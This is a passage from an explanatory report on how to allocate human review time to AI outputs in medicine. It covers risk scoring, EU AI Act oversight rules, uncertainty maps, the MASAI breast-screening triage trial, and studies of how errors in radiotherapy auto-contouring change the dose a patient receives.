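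Rangel and colleagues compared it with a method from the car industry that looks up each combination of scores in a table and gives severity the most weight and detectability the least. That method marked seven failures, all among the 30, and took less than half the time. The shorter list is easier to act on, but it may not be more accurate, because nobody checked either list against real incidents.

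Risk scores from different departments are hard to pool. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* gathered 475 high-risk failures with their risk priority numbers, but warned readers not to use those numbers for any analysis because the original studies had used different scales and definitions.

Detectability also has opposite effects in the two approaches. A failure that existing checks usually miss gets a high risk priority number, but in the allocation model a low ceiling on detection makes a reviewer's minute less valuable. The two are compatible because a high risk priority number indicates a gap in the current safeguards, and more of the same review will not close that gap if reviewers cannot see the error. The remedy may be a new check or a change to the process. Rangel and colleagues recommend preventing failures over detecting them where possible.

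In *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy*, staff in one department used the scores this way to rank 101 items that physicists check in a treatment plan, taking occurrence from two years of the department's own incident records. They prioritized the highest-ranked items, and those with a severity above 7, for automation rather than more human review time. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* adapts the Task Group 100 method to medical AI, repeating the assessment until the remaining risk is acceptable.

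### Targets and nearby organs first

The Royal College of Radiologists applies the stakes argument to AI-generated contours by telling reviewers to start with the targets and the organs at risk close to the planning target volume.

The reason is the dose gradient, which is how quickly the dose changes with distance. Suppose the dose falls by 3 gray per millimetre on the side of a salivary gland that faces the tumour, and by 0.1 gray per millimetre on the far side. If the outline is 3 mm out, the dose at the gland's true edge differs from the dose at the drawn edge by about 9 gray on the near side and 0.3 gray on the far side, so the same error is thirty times as serious on the near side. The College therefore suggests that reviewers focus on the parts of an outline where the gradient is steep, and says an edit is necessary only if it will affect the plan.

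Stakes depend on the treatment as well as the organ. Stereotactic radiotherapy gives very high doses in a few sessions, so contours have to be accurate to the millimetre. Its dose limits also often refer to very small volumes of an organ. Palliative and curative treatment may call for different approaches. Daily imaging has allowed departments to shrink the safety margin around the target, which leaves less protection against a wrong contour.

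This advice is difficult to apply because the College would ideally have reviewers check contours before treatment planning, when they can only predict where the steep gradients will be.

Reviewers must still check every other structure, so the order makes no difference if they have time for everything and stay equally alert throughout. It matters when a clinic overruns or attention fades, because the contours left until last are then the ones with least at stake. For a reviewer who works slice by slice at a steady rate, that order is close to the best plan under the model.

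### Tiers for whole systems

Outside radiotherapy, most proposals assign a level of oversight to an AI system instead of to its individual outputs. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, place each system on a grid of model influence (how much weight its output carries compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (the potential impact of a wrong decision). A system high on both is high-risk, and one high on one and low on the other is medium-risk.

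The resulting tier determines what people do:

- At high risk, a person makes the decision and the AI only advises. The example is bank lending, where a loan officer has the final say.
- At medium to medium-high risk, a person must approve the output before anyone acts on it, as when academic counsellors review predictions about which students may drop out.
- At lower risk, the system runs by itself and staff step in if something looks wrong. Appointment scheduling at a clinic falls here.

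Adding influence is useful because an error does less damage if other evidence is likely to override it. An AI contour has high influence, since the planning software accepts whatever outline it receives. But assigning whole systems to tiers leaves the original problem largely unsolved. A bank that puts its lending system in the top tier still has to decide how long the loan officer should spend on a £500 loan and how long on a £500,000 one. If every application gets the same attention, the bank is back to full review within that tier.

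Under the grid, some tasks can also require oversight that nobody can provide. Kandikatla and Radeljić want a person to confirm or control safety-critical manoeuvres by self-driving cars, such as avoiding a collision. The stakes justify this, but a person has perhaps a second to react and is unlikely to catch an error in that time.

The EU's AI Act similarly requires that oversight of high-risk systems be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider must build suitable oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the organisation using it, or do both. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system.

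Article 14 specifies how much review is required in only one case. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. In other cases, the article does not specify how many outputs a person should check or for how long. An organisation could comply by reviewing every output, by setting levels of review according to risk, or by using another approach that it can defend as proportionate.

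None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law. The law firm Paul Weiss gives recruitment and credit scoring as examples of the first group and medical devices as an example of the second. Contouring software is a medical device, so the 2028 date applies where it counts as high-risk. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

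### Stakes mixed with probability

Most of these schemes are called risk-based, and most combine stakes with the probability of an error. Task Group 100 multiplies severity by occurrence. The Royal College of Radiologists wants more time spent where the software is known to underperform, and priority given to structures near the target. Kandikatla and Radeljić include the probability and detectability of an error in what they call consequence. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as the annotations in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight* show.

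The allocation model supports combining error probability and stakes, since it depends only on their product, p × L. The worked example therefore doesn't support prioritizing stakes over probability. The hundredfold gap between its classes could arise because errors occur in 5% of outputs in both classes but do 100 units of harm in one and 1 in the other, or because every error does 10 units of harm but errors occur in 50% of one class and 0.5% of the other. The best split of review effort is the same in both cases. Likewise, if a risk-based scheme catches more serious errors than an even spread of effort, that alone doesn't show whether accounting for probability or stakes made the difference.

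The argument for putting stakes first is that harms may vary more than error rates. If harms range from 1 to 1,000 and error rates from 1% to 50%, then at k = 0.5 differences in harm can justify up to 13.8 extra minutes of review, and differences in error rate up to 7.8. Severity is also more stable, because a software update can change how often an organ is drawn badly but not what happens when the organ gets too much dose. Some physicists deliberately give probability less weight. The Ontario group based its main analysis on the highest severity score and the lowest occurrence score that any member gave, reasoning that a catastrophic failure deserves attention even if it is rare.

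Going by stakes alone can misdirect review time when the probabilities of error are far apart. Suppose an error on an organ right against the tumour would do 100 units of harm, but the software makes one in only 0.5% of patients, so the expected harm is 0.5. An error on an organ further away does 10 units of harm but occurs in 20% of patients, so the expected harm is 2. With the same detection curve for both, the model allocates 2.8 more minutes to the further organ, while a reviewer who went by stakes alone would give the extra time to the one against the tumour.

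## The case for more review where errors are likely

Spending ten minutes reviewing a correct outline of the spinal cord doesn't help the patient, however much damage a wrong outline would have done. This is the main argument for having people review the outputs that are probably wrong and letting software clear the rest. A department that does this doesn't have to rank harms, which it can often only guess at before there is a treatment plan, but it does need to know which outputs are probably wrong before anyone has checked them.

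### Finding probable errors

A department's own record of past failures is the easiest guide to where errors are likely. Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark saved its software's outlines of the oesophagus, before and after correction, for 402 consecutive lung cancer patients. *In-depth analysis of failure rates and -modes in auto-segmentation of the esophagus* (Thorsen, Knap and colleagues, 2026) reports that two oncologists reviewed every case in which the two versions differed widely and confirmed 53 failures, about 13% of patients. Half of these came mainly from abnormal anatomy. Failures were also more common on scans without contrast dye, and the hospital had developed the software on scans with it.

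A department with this record could review every scan without contrast more closely. At Aarhus, this would also cover many high-stakes cases, because the hospital planned most of its stereotactic treatments on such scans. But the record includes only errors that somebody corrected.

An uncertainty map estimates doubt at each point of a scan instead of for a group of patients. One common method is to train several models on the same task, called an ensemble, and see where they disagree. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation*, made maps for prostate cancer in this way:

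1. They divided 434 patients into ten groups and trained ten models, leaving a different group out each time.
2. For a new patient, each model gives every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) a value from 0 to 1 for how strongly it classifies that voxel as prostate.
3. The average of the ten values determines the outline.
4. The standard deviation of the ten values is the uncertainty. If all ten models give 0.95, it is 0. If five give 0.9 and five give 0.1, it is 0.42.
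5. The planning software displays the uncertainty as a colour over the scan, from blue for agreement to red for disagreement.

Disagreement between models can differ from the probability of an error. Any two of these models shared eight ninths of their training patients, so they may all draw the same wrong boundary if those patients were unrepresentative. Rogowski and colleagues also point out that their measure reflects both the model's limits and ambiguity in the scan. A reviewer can often correct a mistake caused by the model's limits, but where the boundary is blurred, the reviewer may not place it any more reliably than the software does.

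Other tools check a finished contour against a learned tolerance band. Researchers built one for TOPGEAR, an international trial of chemoradiotherapy before surgery for stomach cancer. For each patient, the tool's models predict the band within which an acceptable contour of the clinical target volume should lie. The tool flags the actual contour if it falls too far outside that band. In TOPGEAR the contours came from clinicians, but the same check would work on contours from software.

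Neither a map nor a band takes account of whether a person would do better than the software. Learning to defer is meant to fill that gap. Developers train a classifier on past cases for which they have the software's output, a person's answer and the correct answer. The classifier then sends a new case to a person when

P(software wrong) − P(person wrong) > c / L

As in the pricing rule for financial documents, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. Here, however, the classifier predicts the reviewer's error rate for each case.

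Suppose the software has a 30% chance of misplacing a blurred boundary and a clinician has a 28% chance. On another contour, the software has a 12% chance of error and the clinician has a 2% chance. If review is ranked by uncertainty, the clinician reviews the blurred boundary, which reduces the chance of error there by 2 percentage points. Under learning to defer, the clinician reviews the other contour, which reduces the chance of error there by 10 percentage points.

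However, the classifier needs many cases with known correct answers, which are hard to get when experts disagree about where an organ ends. The benefit may also depend on the payoffs, as in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*.

### Uncertainty maps in front of clinicians

Rogowski and colleagues tested their maps on four oncologists with seven to 18 years of experience. The oncologists corrected AI outlines of the prostate and rectum for 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same outlines again with the map laid over the scan. Three were faster the second time, by medians of 0.7, 1 and 2 minutes per patient, or 14% to 33%. The fourth reported taking about seven minutes in both rounds.

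The biggest change was in areas where the models agreed. The oncologists edited half as many prostate voxels there as before, but there was no clear trend for the rectum. The researchers had expected the oncologists to concentrate on areas of high uncertainty.

Fewer edits in these areas are a benefit if the models are right but a danger if all ten are wrong, and the study cannot show which is the case because it had no independent standard for the true boundary. The oncologists' comments included a concern that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured area. The map also influenced the one oncologist who found it unhelpful, whose ratings of the outlines and of their own confidence changed the most.

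The oncologists always saw the map the second time they corrected a case, so practice could explain the time savings. Maruccio, Simões and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation*. Six clinicians corrected target outlines for ten rectal cancer patients in two sessions, with maps for half the cases in each session. People had drawn five outlines for each patient. The researchers picked one for the clinicians to correct and made the map from the variation among the five, but they told the clinicians that a deep-learning model had made both.

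The maps made almost no difference to editing time. According to the ESTRO abstract on this experiment, the median was 4.2 minutes per patient with a map and 4.1 without. Between the first session and the second, two months later, the median fell from 6.2 to 3.4 minutes. This 45% drop was larger than any oncologist's time saving in the earlier study, so repetition alone could account for the earlier result.

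Clinicians said in interviews that they had little trust in the maps and used them mainly to confirm decisions. Workload, mood and memory influenced their editing more than the maps did. This is fairly good evidence that maps don't save time on outlines that are already good, although six clinicians is a small group. It is weaker evidence about bad outlines, which have more errors for a map to reveal. Maps made from human disagreement show where a boundary is debatable, which may not be where a model fails.

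### Flagging contours in the TOPGEAR trial

A flag on a whole contour gives a reviewer a simpler choice than a coloured map does. The TOPGEAR tool was trained on ten cases, with another 33 used for validation. Wu reports in *Advances in Automated Quality Assurance* that, on 50 test cases, the tool detected 91% of the contours that violated the trial's protocol and wrongly flagged 39% of the acceptable ones.

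The tool performed almost identically on a set of 213 contours in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART I* (2026), with the same detection rate and false flags on 38% of acceptable contours. This was not a fully independent test, because the researchers had developed the tool on a subset of TOPGEAR cases and then ran it on every case they could retrieve. The published figures imply these counts:

| | Violation on human review | Acceptable on human review | Total |
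|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 69 | 52 | 121 |
| Cleared by the tool | 7 | 85 | 92 |

If people had reviewed only the flagged contours, they would have done 43% fewer reviews and missed seven violations. About one in 13 of the contours the tool cleared violated the protocol. That rate may be acceptable for a trial that could not otherwise review every case, but it is high for contours that would go straight to treatment.

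Many contours in this set were wrong, which makes the flags look more useful than they would be where errors are rarer. If only 5% of contours violated the protocol and the tool performed equally well, it would flag about 407 of every 1,000 contours, and eight in nine of those flags would be false. Reviewers would have less to read, but they might stop taking the flags seriously.

However, some of the false flags may have been correct. The researchers treated human review as the standard, but in TOPGEAR a second round of expert review found errors in cases that had passed the first.

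### Letting software choose the order

Some tools direct reviewers to particular slices within a contour. In *Implementation of delineation error detection systems in time-critical radiotherapy*, Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues (2024) tested one that sorts an organ's slices by priority. A radiation oncologist and a radiotherapy technologist at a Dutch proton therapy centre had five minutes to look for errors in the contours of head and neck organs, first in their usual way and then with the tool.

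The two clinicians could choose how much the order depended on the AI's uncertainty, the radiation dose and a measure of error. The error measure was the true difference between the AI's contours and those used to treat the patient, which is better than any real tool could provide. The researchers told the clinicians that an automatic method had calculated it. The oncologist gave it 10% of the weight and the technologist gave it none, while both gave dose at least half.

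They also disliked the order. The oncologist said that "jumping between slices is not logical", and both found it tiring. The technologist often went back to checking slices in sequence, and the oncologist worked through one organ's list from lowest priority to highest. Two people are too few to show how clinicians in general would respond, but there is a plausible reason for the complaint: reading neighbouring slices together helps a reviewer picture the organ in three dimensions.

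Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues then simulated the review of six organs in 42 patients. Inspecting a slice in the usual order took an average of 4.2 seconds, plus editing time. In one version of the simulation, jumping between slices added four seconds to each inspection.

| Slices the reviewer inspects | Average number | Share of error reached | Total time, no added seconds | Total time, 4 seconds added per slice |
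|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, in order | 140 | 100% | 1,036 s | not applicable |
| Only those with an error | 98 | 100% | 855 s | 1,233 s |
| Only those above the organ's dose limit | 96 | 68% | 659 s | 1,031 s |

Even a perfect guide to errors reduced the reviewer's time by only 17%, because 70% of the slices contained an error and the reviewer still had to correct them all. That saving would disappear if jumping between slices added about two seconds to each inspection. The AI in this study was trained on data from only 33 patients. With better software, fewer slices would need correction, and a good guide would save more time.

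Selecting slices by dose, a rough guide to stakes, saved more time but left about a third of the error unexamined, and 80% in the brainstem. The simulation didn't calculate how much the unexamined errors would change the dose to the patient, so it cannot show whether skipping them was safe.

### Triage by risk score in breast screening

Breast screening provides a much larger test, which also measured patient outcomes. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

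Researchers published the detection results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) and the final results the following year. Sánchez reviews both in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
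| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group required 44% less screen reading. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so triage could have reduced reading by about half at most.

Interval cancers are the best check on whether the lighter reading missed more disease. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a normal screening result, before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it met its test. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer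 screening* presents the result as fewer missed cancers, 82 compared with 93, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

MASAI is strong evidence that a screening programme can use one reader instead of two for most mammograms without missing more cancers. Triage's contribution to the higher detection rate is less clear, because radiologists in the AI group also saw the software's marks. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* adds that the trial covered one country, one AI system and radiologists with moderate to high experience. None of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

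MASAI assigns mammograms to tiers by the probability of cancer, regardless of how much harm each error would do. A mammogram that scores 9 gets one reader whether the cancer it might contain would grow slowly or quickly. This probably matters less in screening than it would in radiotherapy, because missing a cancer is usually serious and mammograms differ mainly in how likely they are to contain one. When errors would do similar harm, ranking by probability gives almost the same order as ranking by expected harm. The trial therefore can't show which rule is better for radiotherapy contours, where an error in one organ may do a hundred times the harm of an error in another.

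A Spanish trial of 31,301 women, described by France's Institut national du cancer, let software clear low-risk mammograms without any human reading. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. The programme found 15% more cancers, but it also recalled almost 15% more women for further tests. The gain in detection doesn't show that the cleared mammograms were free of cancer, since the software also helped radiologists with the ones they read.

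### Confident errors

If review follows the software's confidence, reviewers are most likely to miss errors in outputs the software is confident about, such as cancers it gives low risk scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined the scores of past mammograms from women with cancer. The version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which appear between screenings. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening and 44.5% of interval cancers. The update therefore made the software better at picking out cancers that radiologists already find, but not interval cancers. Some interval cancers are not visible at screening, so a low score is not always a mistake.

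Retrospective estimates of the savings from triage may not reveal this problem. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations, in which triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The 2.7% excludes cancers that the original radiologists missed.

MASAI kept one radiologist on the low-scoring mammograms as a safeguard, which is weaker if a low score makes the radiologist less careful. Sánchez cites smaller studies in which readers became much less accurate when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Contour review has the same weakness. If all ten models draw the same wrong boundary, the map shows no uncertainty there, and Rogowski and colleagues found that oncologists made fewer edits where the map shows no uncertainty. The ensemble is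 used because unfamiliar anatomy may well make the models disagree, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Combining probability with stakes

Choosing what to review by probability alone also wastes time on errors that do little harm. An outline may be very uncertain along a blurred edge that receives almost no radiation, and correcting it there won't change the treatment. The allocation model multiplies probability by harm, so reviewers still need to consider stakes even if an automated check improves the estimate of probability.

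In the TOPGEAR counts, each contour had a 36% chance of violating the protocol before the check. Afterwards, the chance was 57% for flagged contours and 7.6% for cleared ones. If every error did the same harm and reviewers found errors at the rate used in the earlier examples (k = 0.5 per minute), a flagged contour should get four more minutes of review than a cleared one. But if an error in the cleared contour would do ten times as much harm, the cleared one should get about half a minute more.

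By the same reasoning, software can clear an output without human review only if the chance of an error is below a limit, and that limit is inversely proportional to the stakes. Suppose a department lets software clear the outline of a shoulder joint when the chance of an error is below 5%. If an error in the outline of the spinal cord would do a hundred times the harm and is equally easy to find, the limit for the cord is 0.05%.

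Showing with 95% confidence that a tool meets the 0.05% limit would take about 6,000 cleared cases with no errors. The TOPGEAR tool had violations in 7.6% of the contours it cleared, which is far above that limit and also above the 5% limit. A flag is therefore a good reason to add review for a high-stakes contour, but reviewers don't yet have good reason to skip the unflagged ones.

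## Can the cost of an error be known before review?

A rule that gives high-stakes outputs more review needs a way to identify them beforehand. In radiotherapy, this usually means predicting the dose a plan will deliver before the plan exists.

The usual measures of contour quality are a poor basis for this forecast. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026), a review of the field, notes that slightly expanding an outline can change an organ's dose figures without a matching change in Dice. *Analyzing the Relationship between Dose and Geometric Agreement Metrics for Auto-Contouring* (Marquez, Wooten and colleagues, 2024) reports that 99.1% of studies of auto-contouring models gave geometric measures such as Dice, but only 23.1% gave the effect on dose. *From Vision to Context* (2026) reviews 13 studies of newer models that outline targets in response to a prompt, and dose was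 not assessed in any of the studies.

### Measuring the effect on dose

The quicker way to measure dosimetric impact is to keep the treatment plan fixed. Researchers lay two versions of an organ's outline over the dose distribution from a finished plan and read off the dose inside each. This lets them compare thousands of outlines, but it doesn't account for how a different outline would have changed the plan.

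The slower way is to replan, making one plan from the AI contour and another from a reference contour, usually drawn by a clinician. The researchers then have to choose which contour to measure the dose on. Measuring each plan on the contour used to make it can hide the error they are looking for.

Suppose a salivary gland has a volume of 30 cubic centimetres, and the AI outline leaves out the 6 cubic centimetres nearest the tumour. In a plan made from the correct outline, those 6 get an average of 44 gray and the other 24 get 19, so the gland's mean dose is 24 gray. In a plan made from the AI outline, the software doesn't limit the dose to the missing part, which gets 55 gray while the rest gets 20. The gland's true mean dose is then (6 × 55 + 24 × 20) / 30 = 27 gray.

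| Method | Dose with correct outline | Dose with AI outline | Apparent effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, dose read inside each outline | 24 Gy | 19 Gy | 5 Gy lower |
| Replan, each plan measured on its own outline | 24 Gy | 20 Gy | 4 Gy lower |
| Replan, both plans measured on the correct outline | 24 Gy | 27 Gy | 3 Gy higher |

Only the last method gives the dose that the patient's gland would receive. If the limit were 26 gray, the AI-based plan would exceed it, but measuring that plan on its own outline would make it look better than the correct plan. The fixed-plan method also gets the direction wrong, although the 5 gray difference at least shows that the outlines disagree where the dose is high.

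Several replanning studies avoid this problem. In *Evaluating automatically generated normal tissue contours for safe use* (2024), Douglas, Olanrewaju and colleagues made plans from AI contours and then applied those plans to outlines that physicians had drawn. In *Large-scale dose evaluation of deep learning organ contours in head-and-neck radiotherapy* (2024), Mody, Huiskes and colleagues also evaluated every plan on manual outlines.

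Another problem with replanning is that planning software can produce a slightly different plan each time it runs. Mody and colleagues estimated how much this matters using a program that rebuilt the plans of 100 patients at a Dutch hospital with the original planner's settings. Seventy patients had photon (X-ray) plans and 30 had proton plans. The program rebuilt each plan once with the manual contours and once with AI contours for eight types of organ.

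| Median change in organ dose | Photon plans | Proton plans |
|---|---|---|
| All organs: rebuilding with the same contours | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| All organs: switching to AI contours | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Brainstem and spinal cord: rebuilding with the same contours | 4.6% | 11.5% |
| Brainstem and spinal cord: switching to AI contours | 5.4% | 6.9% |

Across all organs, switching to the AI contours changed the dose more than rebuilding the plan with the same contours, but for the brainstem and spinal cord in proton plans, rebuilding had the larger effect. The program only approximates a human planner's work, so the rebuilding figures probably overstate the random variation. Even so, researchers who replan without this comparison could mistake a difference caused by planning for an effect of the contours.

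### How often errors change the dose

Most contour errors in head and neck treatment have little effect on the dose. Marquez and colleagues used the fixed-plan method on 4,995 organ outlines from 287 patients at a Texas cancer centre, comparing the software's outlines with the versions clinicians had edited for treatment. The dose was the same for 57% of the outlines, probably because clinicians had used the software's version unchanged. It differed by 2 gray or more for only 229 outlines, just under 5%. The true figure may be higher, since the clinicians may have missed some errors.

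A prospective study of 25 patients, *Inverse treatment planning using deep learning-based organs at risk in radiotherapy*, reached a similar result by replanning. The differences in organ dose were largely negligible, except for one spinal cord outlier, which the researchers judged not critical.

Errors in organ outlines can also reduce the dose to the tumour. Mody and colleagues found that 76% of photon plans made from manual organ outlines met the clinic's goal for covering the larger, lower-dose target, compared with 60% of those made from AI outlines. Most of the failures were narrow, and relaxing the goal by half a percentage point raised the figures to 96% and 93%.

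Endo, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system*, covered more of the body. They tested one product on 120 patients at a Japanese hospital, 20 for each of six regions from the head to the pelvis. They kept the clinical plans fixed and replaced the manual organ outlines with unedited AI ones. The dose and volume figures stayed within 5% for 88.1% of the organs evaluated.

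They also counted how often an organ appeared to exceed its dose limit. Of these violations, 73.7% appeared with both outlines, 24.6% only with the AI outline and 1.7% only with the manual one. The percentages are consistent with about 57 violations, divided 42, 14 and 1.

If the manual outlines were correct, the 14 violations that appeared only with AI outlines were false alarms. A planner who believed them would have tried to protect tissue outside the organ, perhaps by reducing the dose to the tumour. The single violation that appeared only with the manual outline is more dangerous, because the AI outline would have hidden a real overdose.

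The method makes hidden overdoses rare because planners had already shaped each dose distribution to protect the manually outlined organ. Finding one in 57 violations is therefore only partly reassuring. If planners had worked from the AI outline instead, they might have put more radiation into any part of the organ that it left out.

Replanning for pancreatic cancer shows how large that effect can be. *Impact of Using Unedited CT-Based DIR-Propagated Autocontours on Online ART* (Magallon-Baro, Milder and colleagues, 2022) studied 98 daily scans from 35 patients who had stereotactic treatment in Rotterdam. Two commercial programs used deformable image registration, which warps one scan to match another, to copy each patient's original organ outlines onto the new scan. The researchers made new plans from these unedited outlines, then used manual outlines to measure the doses.

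| Plan used for the day's anatomy | Share of sessions that met the organ dose limits |
|---|---|
| Original plan, not adapted | 29% |
| New plan from the first program's outlines | 64% |
| New plan from the second program's outlines | 56% |
| New plan from manual outlines | 93% |

Going without review would still have been better than keeping the old plan, but in roughly a third of sessions it would have caused violations that manual outlines could mostly have prevented. The pancreas is an extreme case, since the stomach and duodenum often touch or overlap the target and move from day to day. The programs also used an older technique than deep learning, although Magallon-Baro and colleagues noted that deep-learning studies of the abdomen at the time had reported similar accuracy. A department therefore can't apply the 5% rate from head and neck treatment elsewhere.

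### Distance from the target

Magallon-Baro and colleagues also examined where the damaging errors were. They divided each organ into a part within 1.5 cm of the planning target volume and a part between 1.5 and 3 cm away. In each part, they compared the volume of the automatic outline with that of the manual one. The table shows the median differences for the first program, in cubic centimetres. A negative figure means the automatic outline was too small.

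| Organ | Within 1.5 cm: limit met | Within 1.5 cm: limit broken | 1.5 to 3 cm: limit met | 1.5 to 3 cm: limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach | 0.3 | −10.9 | −1.9 | −17.9 |
| Duodenum | 0.2 | −2.9 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Bowel | 0.5 | −7.8 | 0.5 | −6.0 |

Close to the target, outlines were significantly smaller in plans that broke the limit, for all three organs and both programs. Further away, none of the differences was statistically significant. In plans that were worse than no adaptation, the real organ lay closer to the target than its outline did, and the planning software had put a high dose into tissue that it treated as empty space.

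This is good evidence that errors near the target matter, but weaker evidence that errors further out don't. In plans that broke the stomach limit, the outline was also too small in the outer ring, by a median of nearly 18 cubic centimetres, and there may have been too few violations to establish a link with these outer errors. The near errors are still the more likely cause, since the dose falls steeply with distance. Magallon-Baro and colleagues suggest limiting edits to the nearest 1.5 cm, but note that the right cut-off depends on the treatment protocol.

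In head and neck radiotherapy, an organ's distance from the target can reveal risks that geometric measures miss. Of the 229 large dose differences that Marquez and colleagues found, 223 (97%) were in organs within 2.5 cm of the target, including all 60 with a Dice score above 0.9. In one patient, the two outlines of the brain had a Dice score of 0.99, but the maximum dose differed by 8 gray because the software's outline extended into a high-dose area at the bottom of the brain.

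A large outlining error can also have little effect on the dose. In another patient, the AI outline of the cochlea was much too small, with a Dice score of 0.61, but the maximum dose differed by only 0.31 gray because both outlines lay in an area of fairly even dose. That cochlea was 2 cm from the target, so an error close to the target isn't always serious.

Marquez and colleagues then repeated the analysis on 91 patients from four other US institutions and concluded that it validated their findings. The support for their finding on distance is weak, because only 32 of the 53 large dose differences (60%) were in organs within 2.5 cm of the target.

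How well distance predicts a large dose difference also depends on how many organs lie within 2.5 cm, which in the head and neck may be most of them. If 60% of the organs in each dataset were that close, 7.4% of near organs and 0.3% of distant ones at the Texas centre would have had a large dose difference. At the other institutions, the rate would have been about 4.7% in both groups, so distance would not have helped predict which organs had one.

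One possible explanation is that hospitals outline long organs differently. Clinicians often draw only the part they need for planning, while the software draws the whole organ. Outlines of different lengths can have different mean doses even when both place the organ's edge correctly.

Distance is still a useful guide to which contours to check first, in line with the Royal College of Radiologists' advice, because it takes almost no effort to calculate and has a clear physical basis. The 21 distant organs with large differences are a reason not to clear contours on distance alone.

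### Organ type and dose limits

The organ also affects how much an error matters. At the Texas centre, 28% of larynx outlines had a dose difference of at least 2 gray, compared with fewer than 1% of spinal cord outlines. The larynx accounted for 68 of the 229 large differences. A department could find such patterns in its own records and use them to set review tiers before a new patient arrives.

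Some organs, such as the spinal cord and optic nerves, fail if a small part gets too much radiation, so planners limit the maximum dose. Others, such as the liver, can lose some tissue and still work, so planners limit the average dose or the volume that receives a high dose. If an outline of a 1,500 cubic centimetre liver with a mean dose of 10 gray leaves out 1 cubic centimetre at 60 gray, the mean changes by only about 0.03 gray. Leaving out the same amount of spinal cord could hide the highest dose in the organ. Endo and colleagues therefore expect small errors to matter more in organs with a maximum-dose limit.

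A third factor is headroom, or how far an organ's dose is below its limit. If an error adds 3 gray to the brainstem, the total exceeds a limit of 54 gray if the brainstem was already getting 52, but not if it was getting 30. In *Dosimetric impact of physician style variations in contouring CTV* (2021), a simulation of radiotherapy after prostate surgery, physicians' different ways of drawing the target significantly changed the dose to nearby organs, but all the doses stayed within their limits.

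In *Dosimetric impact of contour editing on CT and MRI deep‐learning autosegmentation*, Alzahrani, Henry and colleagues (2024) used headroom to define a clinically significant error. For brain organs with strict dose limits, they set the threshold at half the average headroom across their test patients. If the brainstem dose averaged 44 gray against a limit of 54, for example, the headroom would be 10 gray, and an error that changed the dose by more than 5 gray would count as significant.

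This rule avoids treating every 2% or 3% change as a danger, but an average can misrepresent individual patients. If a brainstem is already getting 53 gray, a 2 gray error would put it over its limit, yet the rule would count that error as insignificant. No agreed threshold resolves this problem. A department needs a plan to calculate how much more dose a patient could receive before exceeding a limit, so before planning it has to rely on typical values for similar treatments.

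### How well experts forecast the effect

The evidence suggests that reviewers don't combine all this information well by eye, even though they can see the target, the organs and the shape of an error together.

In *Clinical acceptance and dosimetric impact of automatically delineated elective target*, Koteva, Eiben and colleagues (2024) compared an oncologist's grades for head and neck contours with the contours' effect on radiation dose. The contours were for treatment on an MR-linac, which combines an MRI scanner with a linear accelerator. The oncologist graded 684 contours, half of them AI-generated, without knowing which were which. A third of the AI contours needed changes, most of them minor.

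For 13 patients, the researchers made treatment plans from both AI and manual contours. The median effect on dose was about the same for AI contours that needed minor changes as for those that needed none, and in both groups it was below 3.25 gray (5% of the prescribed dose). Contours that needed major changes had larger effects. The minor errors that also had larger effects were mostly at steep dose gradients. In one case, an error in the brainstem contour had a large effect on dose although the oncologist had given it the lowest grade for correction.

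Although the oncologist was grading how much correction a contour needed, not predicting dose, the mismatch shows that a department shouldn't judge an error's consequences by its apparent size. The reassuring result for minor errors is less certain, because the study seems to have measured each plan on its own contours, which can hide the dose to any part of an organ that the contour left out. The study's cut-off is also looser than the 2 gray that Marquez and colleagues treated as a large difference.

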